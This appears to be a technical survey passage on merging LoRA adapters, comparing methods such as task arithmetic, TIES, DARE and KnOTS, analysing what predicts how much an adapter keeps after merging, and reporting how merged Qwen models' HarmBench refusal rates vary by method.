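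Whether the merged model answers correctly depends on how far the other adapters score wrong answers above the right one. Suppose adapter 1 scores the right answer 6 logits above a wrong one, and adapter 2 scores the wrong one 2 logits above the right one. Their average still scores the right answer higher, by 2 logits. But if adapter 1 is instead averaged with seven adapters that each score the same wrong answer 1 logit above the right one, the wrong answer scores higher. Cross-task linearity therefore predicts that merges get worse as the number of tasks grows, even if the weights don't interact unexpectedly.

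Zhou and colleagues link the property to flat loss surfaces and short distances between models. They studied models with all their weights trained, so it may hold less well for adapters. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a case where merging adapters makes reasoning text leak into a model's answers. It attributes this to conflicts between representations in the final layers and treats the leak as evidence against linear composition.

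### From simple averaging to KnOTS

The standard merging methods all start from the full updates ΔW = sBA.

**Simple averaging** is product averaging with a weight of 1/n on each update.

**Task arithmetic** replaces 1/n with a scale λ that the user can choose:

W = W₀ + λ(ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₙ).

Users normally try several values of λ on held-out examples. With λ = 1, each update keeps its full strength, which suits the example with two separate weights but can change a real model too much. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports that adding four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with λ = 1 lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%. With λ = 0.5, accuracy was 70.5%. None of the four adapters clearly improved this score on its own, so the result shows that a smaller λ protects the base model's existing skills, but not that it preserves new ones.

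**TIES** chooses what to keep separately for each entry of the weight matrix. It has three steps:

1. Trim each update by setting its smallest entries to zero.
2. For each position, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero entries with that sign, then multiply the result by λ.

For example, take three updates with four entries each, and keep the two largest entries in each update:

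| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Update 2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Update 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Update 1, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Update 2, trimmed | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Update 3, trimmed | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sign of the total | + | none | − | + |
| TIES, before scaling | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Simple average | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

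In entry 3, only the first update survives trimming, so it keeps its full strength instead of being cut to a third. In entry 1, two updates agree and TIES averages them. TIES therefore treats shared and separate components differently, which a single λ cannot do. Its drawbacks here are that it drops entry 2, on which all three updates agree, and replaces the third adapter's −0.5 in entry 4 with 0.9.

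**DARE** sets each entry of an update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.02 becomes 0.2 one time in ten and otherwise 0, so its expected value does not change. After this step, two updates seldom have nonzero entries in the same place, but their expected sum is unchanged, so DARE does not correct a sum that is too large. In tests by Aharon and colleagues, DARE with p = 0.5 scored 62.2%, close to the plain sum's score. Many users therefore follow it with the sign step from TIES, a combination called DARE-TIES.

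KnOTS uses the joint SVD from *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* to write each task's update as ΔWᵢ = UΣVᵢᵀ, where U and Σ are the same for every task. It then merges the Vᵢ matrices with TIES or DARE-TIES, using ΣVᵢᵀ to decide what to trim, and multiplies the result by UΣ.

The change of coordinates matters because whether two updates conflict in sign depends on the coordinates used. Suppose the updates are (2, 1) and (2, −0.5). Their second entries have opposite signs, so TIES without trimming drops the −0.5 and returns (2, 1). Rotating the axes by 45° turns the updates into (2.12, −0.71) and (1.06, −1.77), whose signs agree, so TIES returns their ordinary average. Task arithmetic gives the same model in any coordinates, so KnOTS does not change its result.

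### How much the merged models keep

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* compares these methods on rank-16 adapters for the attention layers. Eight of the adapters are for CLIP image classifiers, on tasks from car models to satellite images, and six are for Llama-3-8B, on natural language inference (NLI), where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Each score is the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate adapter's accuracy, averaged over the tasks:

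| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | Llama-3-8B, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 74.4 | 90.2 |
| TIES | 63.7 | 75.2 | 90.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 63.7 | 74.7 | 90.9 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 68.0 | 78.2 | 92.9 |

A merge that scores 63.7 keeps far less than 63.7% of what the adapters learned, because the untuned model can already do part of each task. *Saliency-Aware Model Merging* (Park, Lee and Sohn, 2026) lists the untuned accuracies of CLIP ViT-B/32 on the same eight datasets, which would give the untuned model a score of 60.5 on the scale above. Task arithmetic and TIES each keep about 9% of the gain from training, and KnOTS with TIES keeps about 20%. These shares could be a few points off if the two groups prepared their tests differently, but these merges of eight image adapters would still discard most of what the adapters learned.

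The loss also varies by task. Task arithmetic scores 97.5 on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, where the adapter hardly improved on the untuned model. It scores 41.2 on street-view house numbers, where training raised accuracy from 31% to 96%.

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* includes a harder test that pools the images and labels from all eight datasets. The merged model has to choose among 748 labels with no indication of which dataset an image comes from. KnOTS with TIES classified 46.8% of the images correctly, and task arithmetic 43.6%. An ensemble that used the prediction of whichever adapted model was most confident did worse, at 40.7%, probably because models can be very confident about images unlike those they were trained on.

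### Four explanations of interference

**Misaligned subspaces.** *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* attributes the poor merging of LoRA adapters to different adapters extracting unrelated features from the same input. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of features, was very high between the updates of fully fine-tuned models and much lower between those of LoRA adapters. After the joint SVD, the features that the adapters' Vᵢ matrices compute were much more similar.

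The rise in similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying Vᵢᵀ by Σ and U gives back the original update, and CKA does not change under a rotation such as U, so the rise must come from leaving out Σ, which gives large and small directions equal weight. The adapters still compute what they did before. The better scores of KnOTS with TIES show that TIES works better in these coordinates. But task arithmetic does not depend on the coordinates, so their misalignment cannot explain why it also does badly.

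**Updates that act on other tasks' inputs.** An adapter cannot disturb another task if its update outputs zero on that task's inputs. OSRM uses this idea, and its improvements to merged models support it. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) weights each adapter separately for each input, giving unrelated adapters weights near zero, and finds that destructive interference is not dominant under this weighting. This also fits the explanation, but weights near zero would remove interference whatever its cause.

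**Conflicting signs.** TIES is based on the assumption that updates interfere where they push a weight in opposite directions. Results from fully fine-tuned models give this some support. On the eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, Park and colleagues report 72.4% for TIES and 69.1% for task arithmetic. With adapters, the two methods are nearly level on the same tasks. They are also close on language tasks, averaging 77.5% for TIES and 76.7% for task arithmetic with eight Flan-T5-base adapters, and 54.6% and 54.7% with four Qwen-14B adapters. Signs in the original coordinates therefore seem to be a poor guide to which parts of an adapter to keep. Counting sign disagreements also overstates the real conflict, because unrelated updates would disagree in about half their entries by chance.

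Park and colleagues add that a weight's importance depends on the layers around it, because a large change can have little effect if the weights in the next layer are small. Their method scores each rank-one piece of an adapter by its effect on paths through the whole network and by its agreement with the other adapters. It reached 82.5% on the Flan-T5 tasks, compared with 84.6% for the separate adapters.

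Weight changes of equal size can affect the loss very differently depending on their direction. In *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) split each adapter into its rank-one directions bₖaₖᵀ, measured how fast each task's loss changes along each one, and found that the loss was much more sensitive to a few directions than to the rest. A merge that scales every direction equally can therefore weaken the few that a task depends on, and even a small contribution from another adapter along a sensitive direction can greatly increase the task's loss.

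They also argue that merging shrinks the range of directions available. They measure this by effective rank, which counts the directions in a set of vectors but gives less weight to the small ones. When they treated every rank-one direction as a separate vector, the effective rank was about 70% of the total for the individual adapters, which suggests that the adapters mostly use different directions. When they treated each adapter's whole update as one vector, it was much lower. But eight rank-16 adapters have 128 rank-one directions and only eight whole updates, and eight vectors can't have an effective rank above 8. Much of the gap therefore comes from the difference in the number of vectors and is weak evidence that merging does harm.

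These explanations can all be partly true. The second seems the most useful for explaining interference in the strict sense, because the other three apply only if an adapter responds to the other task's inputs. Those three help predict how much damage the response does.

### Whether orthogonal adapters merge well

Merging two updates can fail even when they are orthogonal, meaning that the cosine between them is zero when each is written as a long list of numbers. Researchers often treat such updates as safe to combine, but *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* gives a counterexample with two tiny networks. One computes max(0, x) with weights (1, 1), and the other computes max(0, −x) with weights (−1, 1). The weight lists are orthogonal, but their sum is (0, 2), and the merged network returns 0 for every x.

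The example proves that orthogonality does not guarantee a good merge. However, the first network labels positive numbers as positive and the second does the reverse, so no single network could match both. The example therefore provides little evidence about merging when the tasks are compatible.

A more relevant problem is that "orthogonal" can describe several properties. Suppose one adapter maps the input (1, 0) to the output (1, 0) and another maps the same input to (0, 1). The two weight updates are orthogonal when flattened into vectors, and so are their outputs, but the second adapter still changes what later layers receive on the first adapter's task. The change disappears only if the second adapter's matrix A maps the first task's inputs to zero.

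Zhang and colleagues tested orthogonal outputs in an October 2025 study. They trained 30 rank-128 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each for one object or animal, and merged every pair. Their method randomly assigns each output coordinate in a layer to at most one adapter in the pair, so the two contributions never overlap. It then doubles the remaining values to restore their average size. As a control, they dropped half of each adapter's coordinates independently, which allows overlaps.

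Five people compared the images and chose the one that better showed both concepts:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Plain sum or orthogonal outputs | 81.3% |
| Plain sum or independent dropping | 84.0% |
| Orthogonal outputs or independent dropping | 52.7% |

The last row is the fair test of orthogonality, because both methods discard half the coordinates, and it shows almost no benefit. The plain sum was probably strongly preferred because random dropping damages image quality, which also showed up in automatic quality scores. The study shows only that forcing orthogonality on the outputs of finished adapters doesn't help much, not that orthogonality hurts.

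This agrees with the earlier observation that ordinary adapters are already close to orthogonal and still merge poorly. It isn't evidence against OSRM, which is designed to keep an adapter from responding to another task's inputs.

### What the 2026 methods change

**Merging under a fixed rank limit.** *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that merging the full updates first and truncating the SVD afterwards can lower the score substantially. Iso-C, which makes the singular values of the merged update equal, scored 75.9 on the eight ViT-B/32 adapters without a rank limit, but 65.7 at rank 16. The equal singular values probably explain the size of the drop. Eight rank-16 adapters can span 128 directions, and if all have equal singular values, keeping 16 of them preserves only an eighth of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

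He and colleagues compress first:

1. Rescale the updates so that the largest ones don't dominate.
2. Find the r output directions U and r input directions V that best reconstruct all the rescaled updates together.
3. Describe each original update by the small r × r matrix UᵀΔWᵢV.
4. Merge these matrices with TIES or a similar rule, and multiply by U and Vᵀ to return to the full space.

With DARE-TIES, this scored 70.7 at rank 16, compared with 65.9 for the best result from merging first with the same rule. A simpler version that takes U and V from an ordinary SVD scored 69.0, so most of the gain comes from the order of the steps. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs tasks with some shared structure.

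**Combining SVD with CUR.** A CUR decomposition approximates a matrix using some of its actual columns and rows. In *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that SVD favours what the tasks share, while CUR preserves changes concentrated in a few rows or columns. They use TIES to merge the adapters once in each form, then take a weighted average of the two results. This scored 70.0 on the eight image tasks and 93.5 on the six NLI tasks, compared with 67.7 and 92.9 for their own run of KnOTS with TIES.

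Their explanation is less well supported than the scores. They report that the SVD directions keep 67% of the squared size of the texture adapter and the CUR directions keep 94%, and that CUR keeps more for all eight adapters. But for a given number of directions, no set can keep more of the adapters' total squared size than the joint SVD's. The comparison must therefore have used different numbers of directions or different sets of updates, and CUR may have kept more only because it used more directions.

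TARA, a preference-aligned merging method from Jeong and colleagues, learns a separate weight for every direction. The user states how much each task matters, and the method adjusts the weights on unlabelled examples until the merged model gives confident predictions. Its objective can put extra emphasis on the task that is furthest behind. On the eight image tasks, the better version of TARA scored 76.3. AdaMerging, an older method that also rewards confidence but learns weights only for whole layers of each adapter, scored 70.0.

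**Null-space compression.** In *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression*, Lee, Jeong and Yoon measure the fraction of an input's length that lies in directions that A maps to zero. They use this ratio instead of confidence, which has no direct equivalent for tasks such as depth estimation. For an adapter that uses only the first coordinate, the input (3, 4) has length 5 and its unused part has length 4, so the ratio is 0.8. During training this ratio fell as performance improved, and a finished adapter was more accurate on inputs with lower ratios.

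The method therefore adjusts each adapter's weight in each layer to lower the ratios on unlabelled examples from all the tasks. These weights do not change any A, so they can lower a ratio only by changing the outputs of earlier layers. Lower ratios also may not cause better performance, even though the two are correlated in training.

The table compares methods on the eight ViT-B/32 image adapters, all of rank 16, using the adapters released with KnOTS. The last column applies the same untuned accuracies as before:

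| Method | Rank of the merged update | Learns from unlabelled examples | Score relative to separate adapters | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | up to 128 | no | 63.7 | 9% |
| KnOTS with TIES | up to 128 | no | 68.0 | 20% |
| SVD and CUR with TIES | up to 128 | no | 70.0 | 26% |
| Compress then merge, with DARE-TIES | 16 | no | 70.7 | 28% |
| TARA | up to 128 | yes | 76.3 | 42% |

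The newer methods do better, but even the best keeps less than half of the gain, and none achieves low loss on every task. On traffic signs, TARA scores 42.9, while the untuned model would score about 35. Iso-C reaches 73.0 on traffic signs in Jeong and colleagues' own run, but does much worse than TARA on satellite images and house numbers.

On language tasks too, a method with a high average can fail on individual tasks. On Jeong and colleagues' own six NLI adapters for Llama-3-8B, TARA has the best average, 80.3, compared with 74.6 for task arithmetic. But its accuracy is only about 43% on MNLI and 38% on SNLI, both three-way tasks where guessing would give about 33%. Task arithmetic gets about 61% on MNLI. Part of the reason may be that TARA rewards confident predictions, which can still be wrong.

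Lee and colleagues merged adapters for 20 image tasks with different kinds of output, such as labels and depth estimates. Their method averaged 92.0% of the separate adapters' performance, compared with 77.2% for task arithmetic. Few tasks scored near task arithmetic's average, which combines 1.3% on labelling the parts of indoor scenes with scores above 100% on several other tasks. The new method scored 85.1% on the same indoor task. RobustMerge, an existing method that learns no weights, averaged 89.9%, so much of the improvement over task arithmetic was already available. On six image-and-text tasks with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the new method scored 82.7 and task arithmetic 81.4.

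Rankings also depend on which adapters researchers merge. For six rank-16 NLI adapters on Llama-3-8B, KnOTS with TIES beat task arithmetic by 2.7 points in the KnOTS paper and by 0.6 in Jeong and colleagues' experiments, but lost by 1.5 in Lee and colleagues'. A lead of a point or two on one set of adapters is therefore poor evidence that a method is better in general.

### Whether adapters merge worse than fully fine-tuned models

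They do on the eight image tasks. The next table shows Park and colleagues' results for fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models alongside the adapter scores above, converted to ordinary accuracies. The untuned model averages 48%.

| What was trained | Separate models | Task arithmetic | TIES | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 90.8% | 69.1% | 72.4% | 49% and 57% |
| Rank-16 adapters | 84.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 9% and 9% |

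The larger ViT-L/14 shows the same pattern. Task arithmetic reaches about 90% of the separate models' accuracy after full fine-tuning and 74% with adapters. The gap remains with better methods, since Park and colleagues' method reaches 85.9% with fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of LoRA, because different groups trained the two sets of models and the adapters were weaker before merging. On textures, for example, they scored 58.3%, compared with 79.4% for full fine-tuning.

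Results for language models are less consistent. On the GLUE tasks, task arithmetic kept about 91% of the accuracy of eight Flan-T5-base adapters, but only 68% of the performance of eight fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models. This doesn't show that adapters merge better, because Flan-T5 had already learned to follow instructions for many language tasks, while RoBERTa needs a new output layer for each one. What the base model learned before fine-tuning may matter more than the number of weights trained. *Will it Merge?* (2026) looks for causes of this kind.

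*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) reports that LoRA usually does better than full fine-tuning on its merging tasks, and attributes this to less overfitting on a small auxiliary dataset. It appears to compare two ways of training on that dataset, from starting points that include models already merged. The result is therefore about training before or after a merge and gives little information about how well separately trained adapters combine, so it need not contradict the image results.

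The reason for the gap on image tasks is still uncertain, and *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) describes the theory of adapter merging as poorly understood. Low rank is an obvious possible cause, since each adapter can use only a few directions and these differ between adapters, but there is evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* varied the rank from 4 to 768, the full width of the model, where rank no longer limits the update. KnOTS improved on TIES by 6 points at rank 4 and by 4 points at rank 768, about the same gain as at rank 16. If low rank alone caused the misalignment, realigning the adapters should have helped much less at full rank.

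Training through two factors may therefore matter in itself. Each adapter starts from its own random A, so even at full rank its early updates favour some input directions over others. Update size could matter too, because LoRA users often choose higher learning rates than they would for full fine-tuning. But a larger update does not by itself preserve an adapter's gain after merging. Lu and colleagues measured a squared update size for the house-number adapter that was 23 times that of the traffic-sign adapter, yet task arithmetic kept only about 13% of the gain on house numbers and 11% on traffic signs. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train adapters and full models to the same accuracy on the same data, match the sizes of their updates, and then merge both sets by the same method.

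## What predicts how much an adapter keeps after merging

Adapters trained with the same recipe can keep very different amounts of their task performance after the same merge. A measurement that predicted how much they keep would let users choose adapters that merge well and help trainers produce them. The main candidate predictors are the base model's prior knowledge, the adapter's training length and learning rate, and the size and direction of its update. Most of the evidence is correlational, and much of it comes from fully fine-tuned models.

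### A score for mergeability

*Will it Merge?* defines an adapter's mergeability as how well it does its own task, on average, after merging with randomly chosen partners. To estimate it, one draws M other adapters from a pool, merges them with the adapter in question, and tests the merged model on that adapter's task. Repeating this N times gives

S = (1/N) × (sum of the N test results).

Each result is an accuracy for an ordinary task, and either 1 or 0 for an adapter that teaches a single fact, so an adapter whose fact survives four of five merges scores 0.8. Most of the merges use KnOTS.

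The larger of the paper's two experiments uses single-fact adapters. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,931 multiple-choice questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about named people, places and works, and got 1,107 right. Each of the other 824 questions got its own rank-64 adapter, trained on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. Each adapter changed one matrix in one layer. With these adapters, the model answered 639 of the 824 questions correctly, and those 639 adapters formed the pool for merging. Each merge combined one adapter with 50 others.

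Some adapters survive merging more reliably than others. If every merge had the same chance of success, scores would differ only by luck. With a success rate of 50% and five trials, about 3% of adapters would score 0 (no successes) and another 3% would score 1 (all successes). The real distribution differed clearly from this.

### Facts that the base model almost knew

The best predictor of how much an adapter kept after merging was how close the base model had been to the right answer, measured as the gap between the probability of its preferred answer and that of the correct one. Adapters that kept more had started from smaller gaps, and training had also raised the probability of the correct answer more for them.

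Dilution alone could produce both results. Suppose the correct answer is g logits behind the preferred one in the base model and m logits ahead after training. If a merge keeps a share s of this change, the correct answer still wins when

s > g/(g + m).

The merge needs to keep only 20% of the change when g = 1 and m = 4, but 80% when g = 4 and m = 1. Logits don't change exactly in proportion to an update, but the example shows that even if merging weakens every update equally, a fact can survive because the base model needed little change to produce it.

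The size of the update barely predicted mergeability, with a rank correlation of 0.10 for the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and 0.09 for the largest singular value. However, the adapters all had the same training recipe, and the average norm varied only from 14.7 to 15.3 between score groups, which is too little variation to predict much. The reported sizes are also inconsistent, because the average largest singular value is about 19 and a matrix's largest singular value can't exceed its Frobenius norm. Perhaps only one of the two figures includes the LoRA scale, which would not affect the correlations.

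The link with the base model's knowledge also appeared for Qwen-2.5-3B, for TIES merges and, less clearly, at rank 256. It disappeared when adapters were merged by simple averaging. The researchers attribute this to nearly all of those adapters scoring either 0 or 1, with few scores in between. The finding therefore may not apply to the simplest merges.

### Tasks that the base model could already do

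The other experiment used 81 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from the public Lots-of-LoRAs collection. Each adapter scored at least 99% on its own task and was merged with ten others at a time. Adapters had higher mergeability scores and lost less accuracy on tasks where the base model was already accurate.

Part of this pattern is built into the score, which does not subtract what the base model could do without the adapter. Suppose that merging always keeps exactly half of what an adapter gained:

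| Base model | Single adapter | Merged model | Accuracy lost | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 4.5 points | 50% |
| 20% | 99% | 59.5% | 39.5 points | 50% |

The first adapter looks much more mergeable, although the merge preserved the same share of both. The PopQA experiment avoids this problem because the base model got every question wrong.

In *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define "retention" as the share of an adapter's gain over the base model that remains after merging. They measure it separately for each adapter in a pair, since a safety adapter may harm a mathematics adapter more than the reverse. They also propose predicting retention from the first 10% of training, but their numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, so the proposal still needs a proper test.

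Mistral adapters with scores below 0.2 had an average update norm of 1.15. The other groups averaged between 0.57 and 0.73, with no steady trend across scores. An unusually large update may therefore be a warning sign. But the base model also knew least about the tasks in the lowest group, and learning them may have required larger updates. The correlation can't establish whether the low scores came from the size of the updates or from the base model's lack of knowledge. An experimenter could separate the two by training several adapters with different update norms for one task, or by teaching the base model some of the facts before training the adapters.

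*Will it Merge?* also applies the finding by giving more weight to adapters for tasks the base model does badly on. If the base accuracy on task i is aᵢ, the weight is proportional to exp((1 − aᵢ)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights less equal. With two tasks at 20% base accuracy, two at 90% and τ = 0.5, the weights are about 0.40 for each weak task and 0.10 for each strong one. In a test on four tasks, the weak ones kept more of their accuracy and the strong ones lost little or nothing. One set of four tasks is too little evidence to tell how well this works in general.

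### Whether merging partners matter

To test whether mergeability depends on the adapter itself or on its partners, the researchers merged perfect-scoring PopQA adapters with partners from each score group. These adapters did about equally well with partners from every group, and the paper concludes that mergeability is mainly intrinsic to the adapter.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The test included only adapters that had already survived every merge, and the survival of fragile ones might depend more on their partners. It also sorted partners by how well they survive merging, which may not indicate how much they damage other adapters. When only five adapters were merged, the score groups no longer ranked in order of their scores, so mergeability depends at least on the number of partners.

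Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute the intrinsic view. They fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP on 20 image tasks, which gave 190 pairs, and merged each pair with five methods. They took 28 measurements of each pair, such as the angle between the two updates or the similarity of the models' gradients, and looked for the combination that best predicted the merged accuracy. To check the predictions, they held out every pair that involved a given task.

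The best combinations correlated with the merged accuracy at between 0.45 and 0.70, which accounts for about 20% to 49% of its variation. The useful measurements depended on the merging method. On average, two methods shared 64% of their five most important measurements, and sometimes the same measurement helped predict success for one method and failure for another. Gradient similarity was the most consistent predictor. (Their accuracy measure divides by the single models' accuracy without subtracting the untuned model's, so it has the same weakness as the mergeability score.)

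The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Averaging a score over random partners removes most of the variation due to partners, and with 50 partners in each merge, their individual effects also tend to cancel. Zhou and colleagues merged pairs, where one bad partner can matter a lot. The choice of partner therefore probably matters more when merging two adapters than the PopQA test suggests.

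### Training for too long

Training length is easier to study than prior knowledge because researchers can vary it directly. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on the eight standard image tasks and the language model T5 on seven language tasks, for 2 to 2,048 steps. They used both full fine-tuning and rank-8 adapters, then merged models trained for the same number of steps. They retuned each merging method's settings every time, so a badly chosen scale should not explain the results.

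These are the average accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/32, in percent. The best number of steps is in brackets:

| Method | All weights, best | All weights, 2,048 steps | Adapters, best | Adapters, 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 65.9 (2,048) | 65.9 | 65.4 (128) | 60.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7 (256) | 69.8 | 67.0 (128) | 61.1 |
| TIES | 75.8 (256) | 73.8 | 66.9 (128) | 50.7 |
| DARE | 72.6 (256) | 69.6 | 64.7 (64) | 58.8 |

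Longer training made the individual adapters about 1 point more accurate but lowered the merged accuracy by 5 to 16 points. With TIES, the merged model ended only about 3 points above the untuned model's 48%. The T5 adapters showed the same pattern. Their merges did best after 64 to 512 steps, and the TIES merge then lost 9.9 points by step 2,048.

In these results, adapters also merged worse than fully fine-tuned models, even though the same group trained both sets and their single-model accuracies were close, at 87.6% and 89.9%. With TIES, the gap was 9 points at the best training lengths and 23 points after 2,048 steps, so overtraining explains only part of it.

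Stopping early did not reduce the adapters' accuracy on their own tasks. Horoi and colleagues lowered the learning rate each time accuracy stopped improving, and ended training once the rate was very low. Single adapters trained this way averaged 87.9%. Merging them with task arithmetic gave 68.0% and with TIES 67.1%, slightly better than the best results with one training length for all tasks.

### Memorized examples as an explanation

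Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorization. They ranked the training images by how far a model's predicted probabilities were from the correct label after 32 steps. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of images accounted for more than half of the loss. Later training therefore concentrates on a small number of unusual or mislabelled examples.

Memorization was measured using 40 models per dataset, each trained with some images left out at random. An image's memorization score is the models' average confidence in the correct label when training included the image, minus the average when it didn't. For hard images, the score rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. It stayed at about 0.05 for images of medium difficulty and never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones.

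This is good evidence that the fully fine-tuned image models memorized hard examples late in training, but the evidence that memorization harms merging is weaker. More than half of the images that the merged models forgot were among the hardest 30%, but a model probably classifies hard images by a narrow margin, so weakening its update for any reason would affect them first. Removing the hardest 1% to 10% of images from training also made the merged models worse. Horoi and colleagues conclude that good merging requires some memorization. That may be true, but the result is also evidence against memorized examples being the main source of harm.

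They also report that interference between the updates grew with training. Between steps 256 and 2,048, when merging got worse, the share of weights with conflicting signs rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%, and the overlap between the tasks' most-changed weights from 28.8% to 29.5%. Their variance measure grew more than sixfold, but it is the average squared size of the changes, so it would rise even if the tasks did not conflict at all. (From step 4 to step 2,048 it grew about 600-fold, not 60-fold as the paper states.)

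Larger updates partly offset the dilution caused by averaging, which may explain why simple averaging is the exception for fully fine-tuned models. Growth alone should not harm task arithmetic, because a smaller scaling factor would correct for it. The directions or relative sizes of the updates must therefore have changed, but it is not clear from these measurements how.

### A different result for TIES

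*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (July 2026) reports a conflicting result for TIES. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They saved versions of each adapter at points from 0.25 to 5 times T*, the training step with the lowest validation loss.

Simple averaging had lost 14 to 23 points by 5T*, averaged over the four tests other than safety. But TIES did best with overtrained adapters, between 1.5T* and 5T* depending on the model, where it scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than at T*. DARE followed by TIES had a similar but flatter curve. The paper therefore recommends training past T* when merging with either of these two methods.

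The table gives the average over the four tests. Where there are two numbers, the first is at T* and the second uses the best training length:

| Model | Untuned | Separate adapters at T* | Simple averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 26.1 | 32.5 | 20.6, 23.6 | 28.7, 30.9 | 28.6, 31.1 |
| 2B | 33.2 | 42.2 | 33.5, 40.5 | 39.6, 43.7 | 36.5, 39.5 |
| 4B | 48.8 (without code) | 59.2 | 48.1, 54.7 | 58.2, 62.3 | 51.1, 59.8 |

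Even if TIES benefits from overtraining, task arithmetic does better on the two larger models and about as well on the smallest, often with much shorter training. The reported gains from choosing the best training length are also too optimistic. The paper chooses the length separately for each test, so no single merged model achieved the averages it reports. Each chosen score is also the highest of eight noisy ones, so it tends to be partly luck.

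Simple averaging can leave a model worse than it was before fine-tuning, so the damage is more than dilution of the adapters' effects. On mathematics, the untuned 4B model scored 61.6%. The averaged model scored 64.8% with adapters trained to 0.25T*, 45.6% at T* and 20.3% at 5T*.

### Why the two studies might disagree

The Qwen study suggests that the higher rank it used may explain why TIES improved. Horoi and colleagues did find that higher ranks reduce the harm from overtraining, but in their image experiments, which included rank 16, higher ranks made the decline smaller without producing an improvement.

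Model size is a weak explanation, because Horoi and colleagues found the same decline in a fully fine-tuned T5 model with three billion parameters, larger than two of the three Qwen models. A constant learning rate cannot be the whole explanation either, because the fully fine-tuned T5 models had one, as the Qwen adapters did, and TIES still got worse with the T5 models. The amount of overtraining was probably similar too, since early stopping ended T5 training after 485 steps on average and the longest runs were about four times that.

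Architecture is still a possible cause. The Qwen models generate text one token at a time, while CLIP is an image classifier here and T5 first encodes its whole input. The Qwen study also trained its adapters on a base model stored at 4-bit precision.

Differences in how the two groups merged their adapters may matter as much. Horoi and colleagues retuned TIES at every training length and kept the largest 10%, 20% or 30% of the entries. The Qwen study always kept 50%, so some of the improvement with longer training could have come from that setting suiting longer-trained updates better. The study also does not specify whether it applied TIES to the full updates or to the factors A and B, and common software supports both. Repeating the Qwen merges on the full updates, with the settings retuned each time, would be an easy way to check these explanations.

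### Loss barriers after overtraining

The claim that low rank keeps loss barriers below 0.35 also comes from the Qwen study. The average barrier between pairs of adapters rose steadily up to 5T*, but because it stayed moderate, the paper infers that users have a wide "safe zone" for merging.

If the loss is the usual cross-entropy per token, a barrier of 0.35 multiplies perplexity by e^0.35, or about 1.42, which is not especially small. The study also uses the mean-based barrier, which leaves out the rise in endpoint losses past T*. For example, if more training raises both endpoint losses from 1.0 to 2.0 and the peak loss on the path from 1.1 to 2.3, the barrier grows only from 0.1 to 0.3, but the peak loss more than doubles.

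The barriers were also weak predictors of how the merged models performed. Simple averaging lost most of the 4B model's mathematical ability even though the average barrier stayed below 0.35. One reason may be that each barrier was measured between two adapters, while the merge combined five.

The study provides no evidence that low rank caused the low barriers, because it includes no fully fine-tuned models or adapters of other ranks. Results for CLIP make that explanation less likely. If low rank helped merging by keeping models close together, adapters should have withstood overtraining better than fully fine-tuned models, and low-rank adapters better than high-rank ones. Horoi and colleagues found the opposite in both cases, although they measured accuracy rather than barriers. A direct test would be to train adapters of several ranks and fully fine-tuned models to the same validation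 loss, then compare the barriers.

### Refusal of harmful requests

One of the five Qwen adapters was trained for safety, and the study tested how often the merged models refused harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. These are the refusal rates for the 4B model, in percent:

| Method | 0.25T* | T* | 3T* | 5T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 24.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
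| TIES | 51.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 50.0 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

With TIES, the merged model refused up to 68.5% of the requests, compared with 25.5% with simple averaging. For this model, the difference between the methods was large at every training length.

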